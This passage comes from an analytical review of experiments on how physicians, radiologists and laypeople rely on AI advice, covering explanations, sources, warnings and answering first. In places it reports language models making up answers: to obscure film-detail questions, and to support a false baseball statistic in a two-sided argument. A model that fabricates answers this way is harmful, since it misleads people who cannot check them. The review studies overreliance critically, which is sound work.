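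The one apparent benefit of written explanations for physicians was a stronger correlation between confidence and accuracy, 0.49 compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI. More accurate physicians therefore tended to be more confident, but they could all have been overconfident. The 0.49 figure and its p-value imply a group of only about 26 people. Written explanations also raised physicians' confidence by 3.5 points, the most of the four displays, but improved their accuracy the least.

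### Medical students on the same task

Laypeople and physicians had different tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of difficulty. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they got every photograph wrong that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for self-rated knowledge of skin disease and other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who rated their knowledge of skin disease higher.

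This comparison is fairer, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both photographs wrong 78% of the time, and the researchers would count her as deferential. Students probably know less dermatology than physicians, so more of them would get both wrong even without the AI's influence.

The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people performed worse before they saw any advice. Among laypeople, the deferential group was right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but weak performers would be more likely to be classed as deferential even if everyone ignored the AI.

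The detailed results don't show the physicians' resilience rising steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI describes it as increasing directly with experience. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the share who were deferential was 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but only 4 points lower among those with five to ten. The estimate for more than 20 years is too uncertain to be useful.

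### Seeing the AI's answer first

The order of the answers did not change people's final accuracy. Participants who saw the AI's prediction first later reconsidered each photograph with the prediction hidden. After that, accuracy in the two groups differed by half a point among laypeople and two points among physicians, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues state that seeing the AI's prediction first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, but their supplement reports no significant effect of order on deference among either laypeople or physicians. They base the claim on the share of deferential participants. Among laypeople, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average for those who saw the prediction first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. The physicians were split across eight combinations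 of display and order, with about 19 in each on average, so 19 points amounts to three or four people.

Columbia DBMI presents the order effect among physicians as a main finding, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. However, the data are compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied specialists working within their own field. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis as free text. The cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

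One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The standard format gave one diagnosis with little or no justification, in about 63 words. The differential diagnosis format ranked five possible conditions and gave a short reason for each, in about 209 words. The step-by-step format gave one diagnosis and the reasoning for it, in about 189 words.

| Format | Radiologists | Model right | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
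|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for its first choice, 80% for its list of five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

One patient, a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye, had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many growths in her liver. The model's step-by-step answer gave melanoma as the diagnosis and the long-standing blindness as a sign that the disease had begun in the eye. Its differential diagnosis listed another kind of cancer first and omitted melanoma.

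Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard format (interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). This comparison bears most directly on explanations, but it is less certain than the 12.2-point gain over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small enough for one to have contained better radiologists by chance. The groups could also have become less comparable because 42 of the 156 people who agreed to take part did not finish.

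### How much came from better advice

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format and 15 in the standard one, so the radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations also had slightly better advice. Radiologists adopted about nine in ten of the correct diagnoses in either format. One more correct diagnosis in 20 could therefore have raised their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point difference. The contribution would be smaller if some radiologists would have solved that case anyway, and about two points if half of them would have.

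Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in two ways, with conflicting results. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case, and the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard format.

They then looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in all three formats. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the standard format, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was not significant. The percentages imply that only eight of the 20 cases remained. These cases were also easy (radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right), which left little room for any format to help. This check therefore neither supports nor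 rules out a benefit from the explanations.

A third analysis adjusted for the time radiologists spent and for the length of the advice and of their answers. With these adjustments, the gain from step-by-step advice over working alone fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its advantage over the standard format fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The step-by-step advice was three times as long as the standard advice, so adjusting for length may have removed part of its real effect as well as any effect of length alone.

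### How often radiologists overrode wrong diagnoses

*Medical diagnoses* (2026), LMU Munich's article about the study, says that step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognise errors. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. Most cells have two figures because Spitzer and colleagues also judged whether each explanation was correct.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis (correct / incorrect explanation) | Followed a wrong diagnosis (correct / incorrect explanation) |
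|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis, first choice | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% / 94.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

Radiologists overrode about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 69% to 75% when it gave a short answer in the standard format, so the full reasoning did not help them catch more errors. LMU Munich's claim holds only in comparison with the differential diagnosis format, where radiologists overrode 20% to 37%.

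In signal detection terms, d' was about 1.9 with step-by-step reasoning, about 1.8 with the standard format, and at most 0.8 with the differential diagnosis. These values are high partly because the radiologists saw the advice from the start, so one who would have given the right diagnosis anyway counts as having followed the model.

Physicians followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). This counts against Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning let physicians verify the diagnosis against their own knowledge, because a faulty explanation should then have made them more suspicious. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument for it, or the reasoning may have drawn their attention to useful details in the case even where it contained mistakes.

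The result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several possible conditions to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of conditions that are not on it. That can't be the whole reason, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The model also wrote its reasons to justify the ranking. In the painful-eye example, it labelled its first choice the best fit and explained why each of the others was less likely. On the logic questions described earlier, short comments on every option, which did not rank them, coincided with much better decisions.

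Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, although they were far more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis with one of them. Experience within radiology made little difference to which format worked best. Step-by-step reasoning tended to give the best results for radiologists with more than 12 years in the field, for those with less, and for specialists working on cases from their own subspecialty.

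Even when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists were less accurate than the model alone. They lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct diagnoses than they gained by overriding its wrong ones.

### Why the two studies differ

In the radiology study, the same model produced the diagnosis and the explanation, so asking for reasoning could improve both. In the skin study, the classifier made the prediction first and GPT-4V could only generate a justification for it, so the text did not show physicians whether a second model would have agreed. The skin study is therefore the better test of adding an explanation to an unchanged answer. The radiology study is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where asking for reasons may change the answer.

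The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Judging from the reported figures, radiologists without AI were right in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the primary care physicians. Radiologists who doubted the model often had their own good diagnosis to use instead. Most of the primary care physicians did not, so a short prediction with a confidence score may have been as useful to them as a paragraph they could not properly judge.

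Both groups were doctors, but only the radiologists were working in their own specialty. The primary care physicians, who averaged six years in practice, diagnosed skin diseases from a single photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. On that task, their knowledge may have been closer to a medical student's than to a dermatologist's.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations as well. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, from 79.9% to 82.7%. The improvement is statistically reliable but small. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

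Chance may also explain part of the apparent conflict between the two larger studies. In the skin study, the interval for the effect of written explanations on physicians, compared with the basic display, is −20.7 to +4.4 points. In the radiology study, the interval for the effect of step-by-step reasoning, compared with the standard format, is +0.3 to +14.2 points. Both intervals include a benefit of two or three points, like the one the dermatologists had.

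## Checking sources, asking follow-up questions and admitting ignorance

Besides accepting or rejecting a chatbot's answer, a reader can read the explanation, open a source, ask another question, search elsewhere or decide that she still doesn't know. These steps matter most to people without specialist knowledge, because a good source can supply the knowledge they lack. In the survey of chatbot users described earlier, searching online and looking at sources were among the more common ways of checking an answer. Experiments that record people's behaviour show how often they check and whether checking helps.

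### An experiment with explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional chatbot. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

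The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with a one-paragraph explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the internet themselves, and they did not find out whether their own answers were right.

The next table shows how often they agreed with Theta, and the discrimination (d') and accuracy calculated from those rates. The last column is based on the assumption that people would agree with a better model at the same rates.

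| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d' | Accuracy, model right 50% of the time | Accuracy, model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 77.1% |

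A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. The values would be higher on ordinary questions, but the differences between the rows still show the effect of each aid.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the small improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') could be due to chance. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. Even with sources, people could barely tell the two apart.

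When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit. It also raised agreement with right answers. If these rates stayed the same, people would be more accurate with both than with sources alone for any model that is right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone would still be safer where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

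People do not seem to have read the explanations closely. They averaged 1.08 minutes per question when a right answer came with a paragraph of explanation, and 1.05 minutes when it was a single sentence. They may have skimmed the paragraph, or read it instead of thinking about the question. With sources alone, they averaged 1.24 minutes when the answer was right and 1.39 minutes when it was wrong, perhaps because some noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it.

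### Wanting to ask another question

After each reply, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied.

| Shown with the answer | Wanted to ask more, answer right | Wanted to ask more, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Adding an explanation more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, and that share was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. When answers came with sources, people wanted to ask more often if the answer was wrong than if it was right, and a follow-up question could help most when the answer is wrong.

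Part of the drop in follow-up questions is harmless. Kim and colleagues sorted 200 of the questions and found that 28.5% asked for sources or an explanation, which some replies already contained. They found that 61% asked about related matters, such as the best time of year to dive at a sunken city. Only 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement, so people who don't ask a follow-up question usually aren't missing a chance to catch an error.

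People who agreed with Theta when it was wrong most needed to ask a question, but they were less likely to want to. Of this group, 33.4% wrote a question, compared with 67.5% of those who disagreed with the wrong answer.

Nobody saw a reply to these questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have helped. Some evidence comes from a smaller study in the same paper, in which 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time.

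Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, although their answers hardly changed. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself, which is weak evidence that an answer is right. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in only 13 of the 48 original cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from asking again.

### Explanations that contradict the answer

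A reader can sometimes catch a mistake without any outside knowledge. In one reply, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. In another, it wrote that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

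Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions seem to have helped, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. As with the school arithmetic problems described earlier, people did not always check what they could.

This result is much less certain than the others because it rests on only three explanations. Kim and colleagues looked for contradictions afterwards in the 12 explanations that ChatGPT had written for wrong answers, instead of writing the contradictions themselves or assigning them at random. The three questions with contradictions may have differed from the other nine in other ways, such as having a less plausible wrong answer.

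The paper also states that people relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. But the gap was only three or four points, which could easily be chance, and people agreed with the unexplained wrong answers about 73% of the time. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unknown how often people would reject a right answer because its explanation contained a careless one.

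Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot these contradictions because the replies were short and needed no specialist knowledge. A patient would find it much harder to notice a contradiction between two statements about drug metabolism. Stronger models probably also contradict themselves less often within a paragraph, which would leave readers fewer such clues to the remaining mistakes.

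### Reading a source and merely seeing one

Opening the sources can help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because a page that contradicts the chatbot's answer is evidence that the answer is wrong. If she only notices that there are links, she may assume that the answer is well supported, which makes her more willing to accept it whether or not it is right.

In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when the sources conflicted with its answer. Several said sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that came without any. Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When its wrong answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

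Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that offered them. The next table gives participants' accuracy.

| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants chose whether to open sources, so the apparent benefit of reading them in the bottom row may have other explanations. Careful people may open sources more often and also judge answers better. Others may open them because they already suspect a mistake. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source rated its justification 4.08 out of 7, compared with 4.87 among people who did not. Their lower opinion could have led them to open the source, or it could have come from what they read.

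When Theta was wrong, people were right about 27% of the time with sources and 19.5% without. This eight-point difference is the reliable estimate of the effect of showing sources, because the researchers randomized only whether sources appeared.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell how much of that gain came from reading sources and how much from only seeing them. People opened sources for a quarter of the wrong answers. If sources helped only in those cases, people would have been right 24.2% of the time in the other three quarters even without sources. For the average without sources to be 19.5%, the people who opened them would have been right only about 5% of the time without them.

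That is possible if people who had no idea of the answer clicked most often, because those who already knew it had less reason to look. Sources may also have helped people who did not open them, since Theta displayed the full web addresses, which sometimes hint at what a page contains. Chance may account for part of the gap between 24.2% and 19.5%.

People who were shown sources but ignored them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no sources. If unopened sources mainly made answers seem more credible, they should have accepted more. This is evidence against a large credibility effect, but not proof, because the people who ignored sources were also self-selected. An experiment could separate this effect from that of reading the sources by showing some people links they cannot open and others the relevant passage from each page.

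Theta's sources were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite other research showing that commercial AI search engines often make statements that their sources do not support. A reader who opens such a source may discover the problem, but one who sees only the link is reassured without having checked the evidence.

Explanations may discourage people from opening sources. When Theta was wrong, people opened a source in 27.9% of cases without an explanation and 22.1% with one. The overall effect of explanations on opening sources could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the fact-checking experiment described earlier, in which people used the evidence less when they had a written explanation.

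### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who can't check an answer can still decline to rely on it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in "Bend It Like Beckham". Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

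Some participants could also get a short answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the model almost always made up an answer. In the first experiment, the model replied live and failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the other experiments, participants saw wrong answers the researchers had saved.

Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when AI was available. In the replication with saved answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%.

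The other three experiments also recorded how many answers were right. Half of the participants in each earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The next table covers the two experiments in which these participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question. The last column gives the remainder after the other two.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | AI | Declined | Right | Wrong |
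|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer on request | No | No | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| | No | Yes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| | Yes | No | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| | Yes | Yes | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | No | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| | No | Yes | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| | Yes | No | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| | Yes | Yes | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Across all three experiments, the share of right answers among people without payment fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available. The AI therefore led people to give up right answers they would otherwise have given, as well as to replace "I don't know" with wrong answers. Average confidence, measured in one of the experiments, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

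Payment made people more careful. Given the choice, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they got more answers right. But payment restored only a small part of their willingness to decline to answer. Under the payment rule, the average participant in that experiment would have lost about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone who has often had correct answers from chatbots has some reason to expect a correct answer about the colour of a uniform. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

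If a model is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" would mostly benefit. The researchers note that nobody has yet tested whether a reliable AI reduces these responses to the same extent. In the experiments, a short answer from an unfamiliar AI, with no explanation or source, was enough to stop most people from expressing doubt. That doubt might prompt the woman with the headache to call a doctor.

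### Prompting people to check

If few people check on their own, an interface could prompt them. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with a chatbot that gave false health information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the design. Each of 477 participants submitted one prompt and rated how credible the chatbot was. They saw one of four versions:

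- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that they had to press to check the information before they could continue
- the same kind of button, but optional
- no means of checking

Trust fell only among people who pressed a button; the warning icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the participants who had the choice decided to check. This rate is higher than in the experiment with Theta, where people opened sources in about a quarter of cases, but the participants here had only one answer to check.

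All of the information was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking would have raised trust in correct advice, or whether the button made people suspicious of everything. People who pressed the optional button also chose to do so, like those who opened Theta's sources, so they may have already differed from those who didn't. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but McVerry does not report its effect separately.

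Hedged wording might also prompt people to check. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a 2025 pilot study in which a chatbot answered quiz questions, half of them wrongly. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and some cited a source on an unrelated subject. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

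The study had only six participants, so these figures are little more than a reason to run a larger one. Together with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that people who did not open the source accepted about 62% of the answers with a matching source and around 90% or more of those with an unrelated one. This difference is puzzling because these people had not seen which sources matched. The results also don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and a person who rejects every answer with an unrelated source will reject some right answers too.

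Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of support for choosing meals. The 108 participants had no medical expertise in diabetes. For each of 20 pairs of meals, they chose the better one for a person with type 2 diabetes, then could change their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, and again after seeing one kind of support. There were 18 people in each group. The support was one of the following:

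- a written explanation
- labels on the foods in the pictures
- confidence levels for the AI and for the participant
- a request to rate their own confidence and the AI's
- questions from the AI about the meals
- a chart of how often they and the AI had been right so far

The clearest result is that, before any support appeared, participants followed the AI's advice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When they had chosen the right meal and the AI recommended the wrong one, they switched 46% of the time (94 of 203 cases). When they had chosen the wrong meal and the AI recommended the right one, they switched 42% of the time (200 of 481). Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, while accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 77%.

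The effects of the six kinds of support are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that four of them significantly increased "engagement", a measure based on changes between the stages. But in their table, the measure is lower with the support than before it for all four. With confidence levels, for example, it fell from 0.183 to 0.033. If the measure reflects how far people's answers moved from their first choice, the fall shows that they went back towards that choice, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought harder.

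The paper is also inconsistent about which aids improved accuracy. According to the abstract, written explanations did, but according to one part of the results, the labelled pictures did. The finding that confidence levels helped is somewhat firmer because it appears in both places, but it still comes from a group of 18 people.

### Detailed evidence for experts

Finding the relevant passage in a long document takes time, which may be one reason people don't check. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that does part of this work for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers. It splits the chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the papers. It then shows which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and which relevant points from the papers the answer left out.

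In the test, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of the papers against critics. Each person edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the source text behind each sentence.

| | Ordinary sources | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
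| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model, but they changed the drafts no more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour. More than half the participants mentioned lack of time. They had about 20 minutes for each draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant reported having "depended on the AI more" because of the time limit. Several also found the interface cluttered.

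But the amount of editing is a poor measure of whether people caught errors. Rewriting a correct paragraph changes the score far more than correcting one wrong number in a 300-word draft. Someone who checked every claim and found the draft accurate would have had no reason to edit it. The researchers did not measure whether the final texts contained fewer mistakes, so PaperTrail may have helped some people in a way the study could not detect. It may also have made them doubt correct claims.

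Even these specialists, who were used to reading technical papers, had trouble checking under time pressure. They did not know the four papers well, because the researchers had excluded anyone who did. A patient with a list of medical papers would be just as short of time and would also have to work out what the papers mean.

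## Warnings, answering first and arguments for both sides

Readers often ignore explanations, confidence scores and sources, or don't have time to use them. Developers can also change the procedure, for example by making readers answer first, giving them arguments for both sides, or sending some questions to a specialist. Most of these changes apply to both right and wrong answers, so they can make people reject good advice as well as bad.

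### A disclaimer, highlighting or a hidden answer

Bo and colleagues tested three changes on 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw one of the following:

- a disclaimer after the advice, reminding them to verify it
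- red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- a hidden answer, meaning an argument that never named its conclusion or a calculation without its last step

The next table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The d' values come from the two percentages.

| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
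| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three changes reduced overreliance, although the result for the disclaimer is borderline. Highlighting and hidden answers also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, but on the logic questions those drops could be due to chance.

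The rise in underreliance was clearer with the jars. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, hiding the answer cut the share of bad advice that people followed from 85% to 57%, and the share of good advice from 91% to 67%. Their d' hardly changed (from 0.30 to 0.26), so they had become more reluctant to use the advice but no better at judging it. Hiding the answer also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

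The disclaimer took almost no extra time and gave the best result on the logic questions. But that result was barely significant (p = 0.04), the study made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and the result did not recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

None of the three changes reliably improved people's final accuracy on either task. The researchers deliberately avoided questions that depend on specialist knowledge, so the results may not apply to someone asking about a headache.

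### Longer warnings about health

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested longer warnings on 500 US adults. One group saw only that line, below five sample conversations about health. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each with a risk, an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. They had to wait five seconds at each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew about the risk. Two of these groups read about risks specific to health, and two about general risks. In each pair, one group also saw cards on how language models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities.

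The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how models work had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.071), although a second test gave p = 0.046, so it may have a small effect.

The warnings did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Participants rated this confidence 3.97 out of 5 without the warnings and 3.85 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In their comments, many said they would verify important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how.

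Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people then accepted fewer wrong answers or more right ones. Without the cards, participants who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted chatbots the most, and the cards reduced their trust the most. That may be a useful correction, but lower trust would be harmful if the chatbot's advice was to go to hospital.

### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

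Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

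Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The researchers call these three measures "cognitive forcing functions".

| | No AI | Advice at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient found, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
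| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the measures also seem to have made people miss some right answers. The table implies that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing measure. If these rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would be about 69% with immediate advice and 65% with a forcing measure. However, the drop from 72% to 67% could be due to chance.

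People rated the systems with forcing measures as more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the measures mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The effects of the three measures did not differ reliably, so the study can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgements. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such measures made people defer to the AI more, and a report of "alert fatigue" among physicians. In the skin-diagnosis experiment described earlier, whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's prediction made no reliable difference to their final accuracy.

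### When a first guess is useful

A first guess gives the reader something to compare with the model's answer, but a disagreement is only informative if her guess is better than chance. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability m, the reader is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

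m(1 − r) ÷ [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r]

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Reader's accuracy alone | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 31% |

The reader in the first row is guessing, so her disagreement is no evidence that the model is wrong, and she should still accept its answer. In the second row, a disagreement is a good reason to check further, though the model is still more likely to be right. Only the third reader should prefer her own answer.

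People and models often find the same questions hard, so a disagreement is less informative than the formula suggests. A wrong guess can also do harm if the reader becomes attached to it. Many people in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms, so the woman with the headache might do better to write down all of hers first, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Arguments for and against a claim

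Hearing both sides gives the reader a case against the answer that she could not have made herself. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on claims written to fool people. Five groups of 16 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw passages from Wikipedia, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw both. The fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments that the claim was true and that it was false, side by side, with no overall verdict.

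The last column estimates people's accuracy if ChatGPT's verdict had been right 95% of the time and they had responded in the same way.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy, verdict right | Accuracy, verdict wrong | Estimate, verdict right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 60% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 84% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 78% |
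| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 85% |

Arguments for both sides protected people from wrong verdicts but made them less accurate when the verdict would have been right. They did no better than the passages. People took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the single explanation. On these figures, the single explanation gives higher accuracy whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time.

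This is partly because the two-sided format left out ChatGPT's own verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. In the science experiment described earlier, the for-and-against explanations came with the model's answer, so people could still follow it.

ChatGPT also argued some false positions badly. In about 27% of the comments, people said that both sides had reached the same conclusion, because ChatGPT had failed to defend the opposite one. But it could also make up support for a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he was fifth. In arguing for it, ChatGPT simply repeated that he was third, and someone who didn't follow baseball could not tell which of the two numbers was right.

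### Debates between models

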